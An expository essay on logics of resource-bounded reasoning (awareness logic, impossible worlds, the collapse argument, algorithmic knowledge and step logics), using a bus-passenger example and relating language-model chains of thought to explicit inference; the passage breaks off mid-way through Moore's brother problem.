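# Logics of resource-bounded reasoning and the reading of a model's chain of thought as explicit inference

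## Logical omniscience, implicit belief and explicit belief

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and belief. Its standard form goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists use it to reason about what people, programs and players of a game know. The standard form describes agents who believe everything that follows from their beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. No real agent has this property, because drawing conclusions takes time and effort, and people and computers have limited amounts of both. Logics of resource-bounded reasoning describe agents who have to work out their conclusions.

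Suppose a bus passenger accepts three things: today is a public holiday (p); if today is a public holiday, the buses run on the Sunday timetable (p → q); and if the buses run on the Sunday timetable, the last bus leaves at nine (q → r). A friend asks the passenger whether the last bus leaves at nine (r).

The sentences p, p → q and q → r together imply r, by two applications of modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. The first application gives q from p and p → q, and the second gives r from q and q → r. Most people would manage this in a second or two if asked. But a person can accept all three sentences for a whole evening without combining them, and miss the bus as a result.

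### Belief as truth in every possible world

The standard model of belief uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Every sentence is either true or false at a possible world, and the true ones are consistent and include everything that follows from them. The worlds that fit all of an agent's beliefs are the agent's doxastically possible worlds. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the usual definition, on which an agent believes something if and only if it is true at all the agent's doxastically possible worlds.

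Each of the three sentences can be true or false, so there are eight possible worlds. Accepting p leaves the four where today is a holiday. Accepting p → q removes the two of these where q is false. Accepting q → r removes the world where q is true and r is false. One world remains, and r is true there. So by the definition the passenger already believes r, before the friend asks and without having thought about it.

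The same thing happens with any sentences. Suppose an agent believes φ and also believes φ → ψ, and pick any one of the agent's doxastically possible worlds. Both φ and φ → ψ are true there, since the agent believes both. The world obeys classical logic, so ψ is true there too. This holds whichever world one picks, so ψ is true at all of them, and the agent believes ψ. With B for "the agent believes that", this is the principle that logicians call axiom K:

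B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

The agent also believes every tautology. "It is raining or it is not raining" is true at every possible world, and therefore at every world that is doxastically possible for the agent, so the agent believes it. The same is true of a tautology ten pages long. The corresponding rule is called necessitation: if φ is a theorem of the logic, then so is Bφ.

Axiom K and necessitation together give the whole of logical omniscience. If ψ follows from the premises φ₁, …, φₖ, then the long conditional φ₁ → (φ₂ → … (φₖ → ψ)) is a theorem. By necessitation the agent believes this conditional. If the agent also believes the premises, k uses of axiom K strip them off one at a time, until only Bψ remains. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, notes that even the weakest standard system describes an agent who knows all logical truths, all consequences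 of anything she knows and all sentences equivalent to it. (Much of this literature is about knowledge, but the arguments used here carry over to belief.)

Logical omniscience is a serious defect for some purposes. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention computer security, where one wants to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large number. The factors follow from the number and the axioms of arithmetic, so a logically omniscient adversary would know them from the start.

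Some philosophers defend the idealisation, and Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, reviews their reasons. One defence is that a theory of belief may perhaps ignore limits of memory and attention, much as physicists ignore friction when they study frictionless planes. Another is that the logic may describe how agents ought to reason, even if nobody does. Solaki rejects both. The comparison with friction would work if reasoning became perfectly rational in the long run, but there is no reason to think it does. The normative defence fails because reasoning well includes allowing for one's own fallibility, and a theory can instead set standards for a moderately rational agent who carries out finite chains of inference and avoids blatant inconsistencies. Hintikka did not intend omniscience as a norm either, since on his account logic determines which conclusions people may draw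 from their premises and leaves open which ones they ought to draw.

### Implicit belief, explicit belief and awareness

One can also keep the standard logic and change what B stands for. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, a paper about how AI systems represent knowledge, distinguishes explicit from implicit belief. An agent's explicit beliefs are those it holds and can act on without further inference. Its implicit beliefs are whatever follows from them, whether or not the agent has worked it out. If B stands for implicit belief, axiom K and necessitation are harmless. The passenger implicitly believes r just because r follows from what the passenger accepts.

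The passenger's actions depend on explicit belief, because a conclusion they have not drawn cannot lead them to leave the restaurant at half past eight. Duc argues more generally that to predict or explain an agent's actions, one needs to know what the agent actually knows. A logic of explicit belief is therefore still needed, and Levesque's was only a partial success. Its agent need not believe every truth of classical logic, but Duc points out that she does believe every theorem of a relevance logic, a weaker system in which premises must have some bearing on the conclusion, so she is still omniscient with respect to that weaker logic.

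Fagin and Halpern (1988), in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, start from a different intuition: before an agent can believe something explicitly, the agent has to be aware of it. They take the ordinary possible-worlds model and add an awareness set A(w) for each world w, which lists the sentences of which the agent is aware there. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, sets out the resulting definitions, which for belief come to this:

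- The agent implicitly believes φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world that the agent considers possible at w.
- The agent is aware of φ at w if and only if φ is in A(w).
- The agent explicitly believes φ at w if and only if the agent implicitly believes φ at w and is aware of φ at w.

If r is outside the awareness set, the passenger believes r implicitly but not explicitly, as one would want. Much of the standard logic still holds, with an added condition. For example, an agent who explicitly believes φ and φ → ψ also explicitly believes ψ, provided she is aware of ψ.

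The problem with that proviso is that whoever builds the model chooses the awareness set, and the logic doesn't explain how a sentence gets into it. The meaning of awareness is also unclear. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four different notions in Fagin and Halpern's discussion: being able to entertain a possibility, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. When the friend asks about r, the passenger understands the question, attends to it and begins to consider it, so r belongs in the awareness set on any of the first three notions. Since the passenger also implicitly believes r, the definition implies that the passenger explicitly believes it as soon as the friend finishes the question, without any inference. On the derivability notion, r can stay out of the set for as long as the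 passenger is unable to derive it in the time allowed. That is a better verdict, but the logic still doesn't represent the derivation itself, only its result.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, describe two students taking a geometry exam that asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned the theorems needed for the proof, but one does not have the theorem about exterior angles in mind and gets stuck halfway. She is still aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees", because it is in the exam question, and it follows from things she implicitly knows. Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore has explicit knowledge of an answer she cannot reach. Kubono and Tojo repair the definition so that facts outside her awareness no longer contribute to her explicit knowledge. However,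 they describe the students only after their reasoning has finished, and deliberately leave aside resource limits and the process of becoming aware of something new.

Sensible restrictions on awareness do not help much. It seems reasonable that someone who is aware of a sentence is aware of its parts, but Solaki shows that this assumption restores closure under modus ponens, because anyone aware of φ → ψ is then aware of ψ. Since r is a part of q → r, the passenger completes both steps of the reasoning at once and without effort. Without restrictions, the models rule out almost nothing. Halpern and Pucella go over a theorem about the most permissive awareness models, which allow an agent to consider no world possible. For any finite set of sentences, some such model has an agent who explicitly knows exactly those sentences. These models can therefore describe any state of belief, but they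 give no information about what the agent will conclude next. Newer filters leave the same gap. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) replaces the awareness set with a topic that represents everything the agent grasps, but the modeller still simply supplies that topic.

### Impossible worlds and weaker logics

Another response adds worlds instead of using awareness. The passenger counts as believing r because r is true at every possible world that fits the premises, so one can add impossible worlds where the premises are true and r is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives one common definition of these as "ways things could not have been". An agent still believes whatever is true at all its doxastically possible worlds, but these may now include impossible ones, which represent the situation of an agent who has not drawn all the consequences.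 It is hard to decide how far such worlds may depart from classical logic. If any set of sentences can make up a world, an agent can believe "p and q" without believing p, and has no logical ability. If impossible worlds have to obey some non-classical logic, the agent is omniscient about that logic. Bjerring and Skipper add that a non-classical logic often misdescribes the agent's reasoning. A program that generates proofs in classical propositional logic reasons purely classically, and falls short of omniscience because its computing power is limited.

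Duc sees the same problem in nearly every attempt to avoid omniscience by weakening the logic. Dropping axiom K or necessitation, or keeping only a few "obvious" rules, produces an agent who believes less. But however weak the rules are, some real agent will fail to believe what they require, since a person can neglect to apply modus ponens even once. Duc also considers the kinds of agent these logics describe imaginary, because nobody's thinking stays within one fixed pattern, and each logic fits a real agent at some moments and not at others. And the weaker the rules, the less anyone can infer about an agent from a description of her beliefs. Duc calls this a dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance.

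Duc argues that the axioms have the wrong form. They state that if an agent knows the premises of a rule, then she knows the conclusion. But someone who accepts modus ponens is able to use it, which means that if she knows the premises and performs the inference, then she will know the conclusion. Duc therefore builds a logic that treats inferences as actions.

### The collapse argument

Bjerring and Skipper prove that there is no middle position in which an agent believes all the easy consequences of her beliefs but may miss the hard ones. Bjerring and the philosopher Mark Jago had published earlier versions of the argument.

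They first define "easy". Let R be a set of inference rules, and count each application of a rule as one step. A sentence is a trivial consequence of a set of sentences if one can infer it from them in at most n steps. The number n is how much reasoning the agent can do easily, so it is higher for an experienced logician than for a first-year student. If R contains modus ponens and n is 1, then q is a trivial consequence of the passenger's three beliefs, but r is not.

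Now take an agent for whom n is at least 1, and a sentence ψ that the rules in R allow one to derive from a set of premises Γ. The middle position requires all of the following to be possible together:

1. The agent believes every premise in Γ.
2. The agent believes every trivial consequence of what she believes.
3. The agent does not believe ψ.

Since ψ follows from Γ by the rules in R, it has a derivation, which is a finite list of sentences ψ₁, ψ₂, …, ending in ψ, in which each line follows from the premises and earlier lines by one application of a rule. By condition 1, the agent believes the premises. The sentence ψ₁ is one step away from them, so it is a trivial consequence of her beliefs, and by condition 2 she believes it. Then ψ₂ is one step away from her beliefs, so she believes it too. The same reasoning applies to every later line, so she believes ψ, which contradicts condition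 3. If R is complete for classical propositional logic, an agent who believes all the trivial consequences of her beliefs believes all their classical consequences.

The passenger's derivation has only two lines. Condition 2 puts q among the passenger's beliefs, and because r follows in one more step, r must be among them too. Condition 2 describes a single state of belief, so that state contains every line of every derivation from the beginning, including derivations that would take a century to write out.

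The same argument applies to impossible worlds. A world that contains every trivial consequence of the sentences true at it contains every consequence that R allows. Bjerring had proved a similar result in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, using a distinction between blatant and subtle impossibilities. "It rains and it does not rain" is blatantly impossible, whereas a logical falsehood that takes a long proof to expose is subtly impossible. Ideally, a set of worlds would include some subtly impossible ones, to represent what a limited reasoner fails to rule out, but no blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring shows that no such set exists if every world has to be complete.

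Bjerring and Skipper find it plausible that a single use of modus ponens or a similar rule is always trivial. One might object that the thousandth use in a row is surely harder than the first, if only because people get tired and lose their place. The objection is fair, but it makes the difficulty of a step depend on how much reasoning the agent has already done, and a list of her beliefs at one moment doesn't include that.

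Bjerring's paper also describes a reasoner who can be relied on for exactly one step of inference. Someone who knows (A ∧ B) ∧ C will always know C, but may fail to know A, which is two steps away. This apparent middle position is stable only if the sentences the reasoner starts with are kept separate from those that one step adds. If C and A ∧ B are added to the starting sentences, A is then one step away, and the collapse begins again.

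The passenger can answer "yes" at once when someone asks whether the buses are running on the Sunday timetable. Bjerring and Skipper's explanation is that the question prompts an inference, which takes the passenger from a belief state containing p and p → q to one that also contains q. Because of the collapse argument, one cannot explain such answers in general by supposing that competent agents already believe whatever they can answer so easily. On their account, competence is an ability to move between belief states, so a description of a competent agent must include both her beliefs and which further states she can reach in how many steps. The passenger starts with three beliefs, one step from q and two steps from r. If n is 2, the passenger could answer the friend's question about r immediately without having believed r beforehand. Bjerring and Skipper build a logic of such moves, and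 Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, models how much computation an agent's inferences take as she carries out a task.

### Language models

The distinction between what an agent has already concluded and what it could conclude with more work also applies to language models. Given a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, a language model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. One run of this computation, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work the model can do in a single pass. The system then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

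Given the passenger's three sentences and the friend's question, a model can produce "yes" as the first token of its answer. It can also first write that today is a holiday, so the buses run on the Sunday timetable, so the last one leaves at nine, and then answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Its tokens become part of the input to every later pass, so once the model has written q, it can use q to reach r. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, for instance for a correct answer.

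Researchers on language models also use "implicit" and "explicit", in more than one sense. In the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning is explicit when the intermediate steps appear as text along with the answer, and implicit when they stay inside the network. Levesque's distinction concerns whether the agent holds the conclusion, not where the steps occur, so in principle a model could reach an explicit belief by steps that never appear as text. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) uses the terms in a sense closer to Levesque's. There, a chatbot's explicit knowledge is what one can get by asking it questions, and it has to be fairly easy to compute. Its implicit knowledge includes all of that and is generally much larger, since it can contain the answers to arbitrarily hard combinatorial problems. According to the paper, what a model produces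 through a chain of thought could count as either, depending on how one looks at it.

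## Algorithmic knowledge: knowing what one can compute

Awareness logic does not specify how a sentence gets into the awareness set. *Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), instead gives the agent an algorithm and defines explicit knowledge as whatever the algorithm can confirm.

The work on algorithmic knowledge was concerned with programs whose actions depend on knowledge. Suppose machine A keeps sending a message to machine B until A knows that B has received it. A third machine, C, then sends A something that C could not have sent unless B already had the message. A's information now implies that B has the message, so A implicitly knows this and could stop. In practice, A's program would only check for an acknowledgement from B, and A would keep sending until one arrived. Designers who write "once A knows" usually mean a test of this kind, which is something A can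 compute.

### The definition

At each moment, every agent in the model has a local state, which contains all the information the agent has. The agent cannot tell two situations apart if its local state is the same in both. It implicitly knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. This is the standard definition of knowledge, so implicit knowledge has all the properties of logical omniscience.

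Halpern and colleagues then split the local state into a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the agent's knowledge algorithm and ℓ is its data. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data as input, and always stops with "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent explicitly knows φ, written Xφ, under one condition:

Xφ is true if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

"No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is weaker than knowing that φ is false. If the friend asks the bus passenger whether it is raining at the terminus, "No" means only that the passenger doesn't know that it is raining there. "?" means that the algorithm could not work out whether the agent knows φ. In both cases the agent lacks explicit knowledge of φ, and the logic does not distinguish between them.

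The model makes the algorithm part of the agent's state because, for any given sentence, a correct algorithm trivially exists. If one algorithm returns "Yes" to everything and another returns "No" to everything, one of the two gives the right answer about whether the agent implicitly knows the sentence. The agent could run either, but it has no idea which one to run. Having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it, so the model fixes which algorithm the agent uses in each state. The algorithm can change between states, for instance because the agent has learned a better method.

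### The passenger's algorithm

The passenger's data consists of p, p → q and q → r. Consider two algorithms that the passenger might have.

The look-up algorithm returns "Yes" if the sentence is in the data and "?" otherwise. With this algorithm, the passenger explicitly knows p and the two conditionals, but not q or r.

The one-step algorithm also starts by looking up the sentence φ in the data. If φ isn't there, the algorithm searches for a pair of sentences ψ and ψ → φ, and returns "Yes" if it finds one. When asked about q, it finds p and p → q, so it returns "Yes". When asked about r, it finds q → r, but q itself is not in the data, so it returns "?".

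With the one-step algorithm, Xq and X(q → r) are true but Xr is false, so the passenger's explicit knowledge is not closed under modus ponens, even though the algorithm uses modus ponens. This is how the definition avoids the collapse argument, which assumes that whatever the agent concludes becomes a belief from which she can immediately conclude more. Here the algorithm can output q, but q doesn't become a premise unless something writes it into the data.

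If the passenger does remember q after answering a question about it, the data in the next state is p, p → q, q → r and q, and the same algorithm returns "Yes" for r. A friend therefore gets a positive answer about the last bus only after getting one about the Sunday timetable.

The example depends on how much computation fits into one state. Halpern and colleagues distinguish time in the model, which passes in rounds, from time in complexity theory, which counts the instructions a computation carries out. A round is whatever unit of activity is convenient, such as the time a machine needs to send a message to all the others. The knowledge algorithm has to finish within one round, so a round might include any number of instructions up to some polynomial bound. If a computation needs more than one round, the modeller has to divide it over successive states. Step logics, which add newly deduced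 sentences at each moment, are the special case where the algorithm only looks sentences up.

### Sound algorithms, complete algorithms and belief

An algorithm is sound if, in every situation where the agent uses it, it returns "Yes" only when Kφ is true and "No" only when Kφ is false. Soundness is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. An algorithm is complete if it never returns "?".

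If an algorithm is both sound and complete, Xφ and Kφ are true in the same cases, and the agent is logically omniscient again. A limited agent with a sound algorithm must therefore return "?" for some sentences. Halpern and colleagues connect soundness with an agent's rationality and completeness with its expertise, because an expert has to return "?" less often. For many purposes, an algorithm only needs to be complete for a particular set of sentences and a particular range of data. A program contains finitely many tests for knowledge, so its algorithm needs definite answers only for the sentences it tests, in the states where it tests them.

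The definition of X does not require soundness. If the passenger has the date wrong and today is not a holiday, the data still contains p, so the one-step algorithm returns "Yes" for p and, by a valid inference, for q. Xp is then true although p is false. Xφ by itself therefore expresses belief, and it expresses knowledge only when the algorithm is sound. An algorithm can be unsound in this sense without making a logical mistake, because its data may be wrong.

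If the algorithm is sound, explicit knowledge also satisfies Fagin and Halpern's definition in awareness logic. We can call the agent aware of φ if the algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" to it. Then she explicitly knows φ if and only if she implicitly knows φ and is aware of it. If the algorithm answers "Yes", she is aware of φ by definition and implicitly knows it by soundness. Conversely, if she implicitly knows φ and is aware of it, the algorithm must answer "Yes", because a sound algorithm cannot answer "No" to something she implicitly knows.

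This explains where the awareness set comes from, but it also changes what awareness means. The geometry student's algorithm returns "?" for the answer she cannot reach, so in this sense she is unaware of that answer even while she reads it in the exam question. She therefore does not count as knowing it, which is the right result.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Dividing the local state into data and an algorithm separates factual knowledge, held in the data, from knowledge of how to use it, held in the algorithm. In the card game blackjack, a naive player's data is usually just the cards in hand and those face up on the table, and the player uses a simple rule to decide whether to draw another. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and uses a more sophisticated rule. The odds are against the naive player, but the extra data and the better rule turn them in favour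 of a good enough counter.

The division between data and procedure isn't always obvious. An encrypted message determines its own content, so everyone who receives it implicitly knows what it says, but only someone with the key can compute it. Halpern and colleagues let the modeller treat the key either as data or as part of the decryption procedure. The passenger's conditionals are similar. The passenger might remember "on public holidays the buses run on the Sunday timetable" as a fact, or might have the habit of checking the Sunday page on those days.

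Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that knowing how is more basic than knowing that. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson explains the difference by noting that people have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. On this view, to know something is to have an algorithm that answers a family of questions in a reasonable time.

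A difficulty is that any one question belongs to many families. People generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but it is easy when the number ends in 0, so someone who notices the last digit of 432,150 can answer at once. The person needs a fast method and also has to recognise that it applies, a point Halpern and colleagues made with their two trivial algorithms. Aaronson does not think complexity theory has come close to solving the problem of omniscience.

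### Algorithms made of deduction rules

Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* studies agents whose algorithm searches for a derivation. The agent has a finite set of observations and a fixed set of deduction rules, and it explicitly knows φ if and only if φ can be derived from the observations using these rules. Implicit knowledge also depends on the observations, because two states look alike to the agent exactly when it has observed the same things in both.

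Pucella's main example is an eavesdropper in what security researchers call the Dolev–Yao model. The eavesdropper can take messages apart and can decrypt them with the right key, but cannot break the encryption. In words, the rules are:

- If you have received a message, you have it.
- If you have two messages joined together, you have each of them.
- If you have an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, you have the message inside.

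Suppose the eavesdropper intercepts two encrypted messages. The first contains a secret m and can be opened only with key 1. The second contains key 1 and can be opened only with key 2. Pucella counts the eavesdropper as possessing any message contained in an intercepted one, so the eavesdropper possesses m and implicitly knows this. The knowledge is not explicit, because the rules provide no way to derive m. If the eavesdropper then intercepts key 2, it can derive key 1 from the second message and m from the first, and the knowledge becomes explicit.

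Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, show why one might want an algorithm that goes beyond these rules. They imagine an agent who sends out her secret key one bit at a time. Anyone listening would soon have the key, but no Dolev–Yao rule lets an eavesdropper assemble it from the bits. One can represent a more capable eavesdropper by changing only the algorithm, so that it checks for this pattern.

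Each deduction rule becomes an axiom about explicit knowledge. A rule that leads from t₁, …, tₙ to t becomes

(Xt₁ ∧ … ∧ Xtₙ) → Xt

If modus ponens is one of the rules, the result is (Xφ ∧ X(φ → ψ)) → Xψ, which is axiom K with X in place of B. A derivation can have any number of lines, so a passenger with this rule explicitly knows r. Pucella's agents are thus omniscient with respect to their own rules. The defence is that the modeller can choose rules for which the search is fast. Pucella identifies a class of "local" rule systems, in which a derivation needs only parts of the premises, the conclusion and the rules. For these systems, which include the Dolev–Yao rules, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a derivation exists.

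### Algorithms that make mistakes

Many useful algorithms make random choices and are sometimes wrong. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, treat the outcomes of those choices as an additional input, so the algorithm is deterministic once that input is fixed. They then ask how much one learns from a "Yes" answer.

In one of their examples, Bob has a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. His algorithm tosses it once and returns "Yes, double-headed" if it lands heads. The probability of "Yes" is 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair. They define the weight of evidence that an answer gives a hypothesis as the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. A "Yes" therefore gives the double-headed hypothesis a weight of

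1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

This is not the probability that the coin is double-headed, which also depends on how likely that was beforehand. If one coin in a hundred is double-headed, the probability after one "Yes" is still only about 2%.

More generally, they call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for φ if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false. Bob's algorithm is (1, 1/2)-reliable. With a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm, a "Yes" raises the probability of φ from 1% to more than 90%, which may be enough to act on. A language model that samples its tokens could count as a fallible algorithm of this sort.

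### Four approaches with the same expressive power

Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches to omniscience: algorithmic knowledge, awareness, impossible worlds and the syntactic approach, which lists the sentences the agent knows. The theorem that permissive awareness models can describe any state of belief holds for all four. For any finite set F of sentences and any consistent set of facts about the world, each approach has a model where those facts hold and the agent explicitly knows exactly the sentences in F.

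The proof just builds the models:

- In the syntactic model, the list is F.
- In the awareness model, the agent considers no world possible and the awareness set is F. Every sentence is trivially true at all the worlds the agent considers possible, because there are none, so only the awareness set matters.
- In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers a single impossible world, where exactly the sentences in F are true.
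- In the algorithmic model, the algorithm returns "Yes" for the sentences in F and for nothing else.

The theorem fails if the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world. In an awareness model or an impossible-worlds model, everything she explicitly knows must then be true at that world, so she cannot explicitly know both p and ¬p. The list-based and algorithmic approaches do not have this restriction, because they define explicit knowledge without using worlds.

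The condition matters most when probabilities are added, since an agent needs some worlds to assign them to. Awareness models then give logically equivalent sentences the same probability, even if the agent has not noticed the equivalence, whereas impossible-worlds models can give them different probabilities.

Even where the theorem holds, the approaches explain a state of knowledge in different ways, and Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing between them case by case. An algorithm works well when one knows roughly how the agent computes. If Alice only cares whether an eavesdropper has decrypted her message, and has no idea how the eavesdropper would do it, an awareness set is more convenient. If she is unsure whether some large number is prime, a natural model includes a world where it is prime and a world where it isn't, although one of them must be impossible.

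### Does explicit knowledge obey any laws?

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that if the algorithm can be anything, explicit knowledge has no interesting properties. The only valid principles are those of propositional logic, with each sentence of the form Xφ treated as an unanalysed unit. This looks like a serious weakness because an arbitrary algorithm can amount to a list of known sentences, as the proof of the theorem shows. Aaronson calls it a vacuous solution to say that a person's knowledge is a list of sentences that happens not to be closed under deduction, since the list doesn't explain how or why the person knows anything.

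Some laws do connect the two kinds of knowledge. Because the algorithm and the data are both in the local state, the agent's explicit knowledge is the same in all the situations she cannot tell apart. So Xφ implies KXφ, and ¬Xφ implies K¬Xφ. If the algorithm is sound, Xφ → φ also holds. The more important reply, from Pucella, is that the absence of general laws is a reason to study particular classes of algorithm, and that for algorithms made of deduction rules one can derive the laws directly from the rules.

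I find this reply convincing for machines, whose designers know the algorithm, but much less helpful for people, because nobody can write down the algorithms they use. Without independent evidence about how the passenger reasons, one could explain any pattern of answers by choosing a suitable algorithm afterwards.

### Is knowledge that one must compute explicit?

Duc, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, objects to the word "explicit". He classes Levesque's logic as a logic of implicit belief, along with a model by Kurt Konolige in which an agent believes whatever its own inference rules can derive. In both, the agent must still infer what it supposedly believes before it can use it. Duc considers algorithmic knowledge implicit for the same reason. A travelling salesman may have an algorithm for finding the shortest route through all the towns, but he doesn't know which road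 to take until he has run it.

Requiring the algorithm to finish within one round is a partial answer. If the agent can act at most once per round, a computation that fits inside a round does not delay any action. This answer works for the one-step algorithm, provided that a round is long enough for one use of modus ponens, but not for an algorithm that takes longer than the agent has to decide.

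The definition has another problem besides speed. It concerns what the algorithm would return if queried, so Xq is true of the passenger with the one-step algorithm even if nobody ever asks about the Sunday timetable. A program with a built-in test for q will run the query when it reaches the test, but a passenger at dinner may never ask the question, and then q has no effect on when they leave the restaurant. I think Duc is right on this point, and the one-step algorithm gives the passenger only the ability to reach q quickly.

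Duc's own proposal attaches a time to knowledge. An agent knows φ within x units of time if she can reliably derive it in that time if she chooses to. Her explicit knowledge is what she knows within zero units. In the terms of Halpern and colleagues, this corresponds to the look-up algorithm, which makes no inferences. The passenger then explicitly knows q only once q is in the data, and any reasoning must consist of changes to the data from one state to the next.

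## Step logics: beliefs that change as reasoning takes time

If an agent's explicit beliefs are the sentences already in its data, a model of reasoning has to describe how the data change from one moment to the next, as step logics do. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) complain that logicians usually study only the complete set of theorems that follow from some axioms. They picture these theorems collecting in a "final tray", with logicians ignoring when and how each one got there. But someone reasoning about everyday life never reaches a final set of conclusions, because new information keeps arriving and the world changes while they think.

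Proponents of step logics also object that in most logics for limited agents, including Levesque's logic and awareness logic, the agent has fewer beliefs but still has all of them at once.

### The parts of a step logic

Time passes in steps, and at each step the agent has a finite set of beliefs. A step logic consists of a formal language for these beliefs and two functions:

- The observation function, OBS, gives the finite set of sentences that the agent learns from outside at each step.
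- The inference function, INF, takes the agent's history, which is the sequence of its belief sets and observations so far, and returns its next set of beliefs.

If Tᵢ is the set of beliefs at step i, then

T₀ = ∅

Tᵢ = INF(⟨T₀, OBS(1)⟩, ⟨T₁, OBS(2)⟩, …, ⟨Tᵢ₋₁, OBS(i)⟩)

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's most developed system, SL₇, has a predicate for time and another for the agent's past beliefs. Now(i) means that the time is now i, and K(i, φ) means that the agent believed φ at step i. (This K is a predicate in the agent's own language, unlike the K for implicit knowledge in algorithmic knowledge.) The main rules lead from step i to step i + 1:

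- **Clock:** the agent believes Now(i + 1).
- **Observation:** the agent believes every sentence in OBS(i + 1).
- **Modus ponens:** if the agent believed φ and φ → ψ at step i, it believes ψ.
- **Introspection:** if φ was part of some belief at step i but was not itself a belief, the agent believes ¬K(i, φ).
- **Contradiction:** if the agent believed both φ and ¬φ at step i, it believes Contra(i, φ, ¬φ), which records the clash.
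- **Inheritance:** if the agent believed φ at step i, it still believes φ, unless φ has the form Now(j) or the agent had at step i just recorded a contradiction involving φ.

At each step, the agent applies every rule wherever it fits, and keeps a belief only if some rule produces it again. So it can lose beliefs by continuing to reason. For example, an agent that believes Now(3) replaces that belief with Now(4) one step later.

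A changing clock also lets the agent act on time. Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, in *Active Logics*, describe a robot that wakes at eight, takes one step per second and believes that if it is noon, it should eat. After 14,400 steps it comes to believe that it is noon, and only then does it conclude that it should eat.

### The passenger's beliefs over time

Suppose the bus passenger learns p, p → q and q → r at step 1, and introspects only about sentences concerning the holiday and the buses. SL₇ gives these beliefs:

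| Step | Beliefs kept from the previous step | New beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | none | Now(1), p, p → q, q → r |
| 2 | p, p → q, q → r | Now(2), q, ¬K(1, q), ¬K(1, r) |
| 3 | p, p → q, q → r, q, ¬K(1, q), ¬K(1, r) | Now(3), r, ¬K(2, r) |

At step 2 the passenger believes q and q → r but not r, so the beliefs at a single step are not closed under modus ponens. Bjerring and Skipper's collapse argument applies only to an agent who already believes every trivial consequence of her beliefs. In SL₇ the agent believes those consequences only at the next step, when they may have further consequences she has not yet drawn.

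SL₇ also has its own notion of awareness, in which an agent is aware of every sentence that is part of one of its beliefs. The passenger is therefore aware of r from step 1, because r is part of q → r. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, this awareness would make the passenger's implicit belief in r explicit. In SL₇, it only lets the passenger notice, at step 2, that r was not among their beliefs at step 1.

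The modeller decides how much reasoning fits into a step. In one of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's examples, an agent learns at step 1 that birds fly and at step 3 that Tweety is a bird. It already believes at step 3 that Tweety flies, because the inference function draws conclusions from observations as they arrive. With a similar function, the passenger would believe q at step 1 and r at step 2.

### The agent's theory and the theory about the agent

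Every step logic pairs an agent theory, which is the changing set of beliefs just described, with a meta-theory, which is an ordinary first-order theory about the agent. The meta-theory proves K(i, φ) if and only if the agent believes φ at step i. For the passenger, it proves K(2, q) and K(3, r).

Like any ordinary theory, the meta-theory has a final set of theorems, which does no harm because nobody treats them as the agent's beliefs. It also stays consistent when the agent's beliefs are inconsistent, since K(5, φ) and K(5, ¬φ) can both be true. Ideally, it proves either K(i, φ) or ¬K(i, φ) for every step i and every sentence φ. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this analytic completeness and proved it for their simplest pair, whose agent deduces only tautologies.

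### Why self-knowledge is one step late

The passenger lacks r at step 1 but cannot believe ¬K(1, r) until step 2. If an agent could add ¬K(1, r) to its beliefs at step 1, it would change the set of beliefs it was inspecting. The set would contain ¬K(1, r) after the inspection but not before, so there would be no clear answer to what the agent believed at step 1.

The set would also become infinite, because there are infinitely many sentences that the agent does not believe. Limiting introspection to parts of current beliefs would not prevent this, because the new belief ¬K(1, r) contains K(1, r), which the agent does not believe either. The agent would then have to add ¬K(1, K(1, r)), and so on. If introspection takes a step, the agent adds only finitely many such sentences at a time.

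### The brother problem

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis test SL₇ on a problem from Robert Moore. A man reasons that he has no brother, because if he had one, he would know. Let B be "I have a brother" and P be "my parents have two sons". At step 1 the man learns P → B and also

∀i [(Now(i) ∧ ¬K(i − 1, B)) → ¬B]

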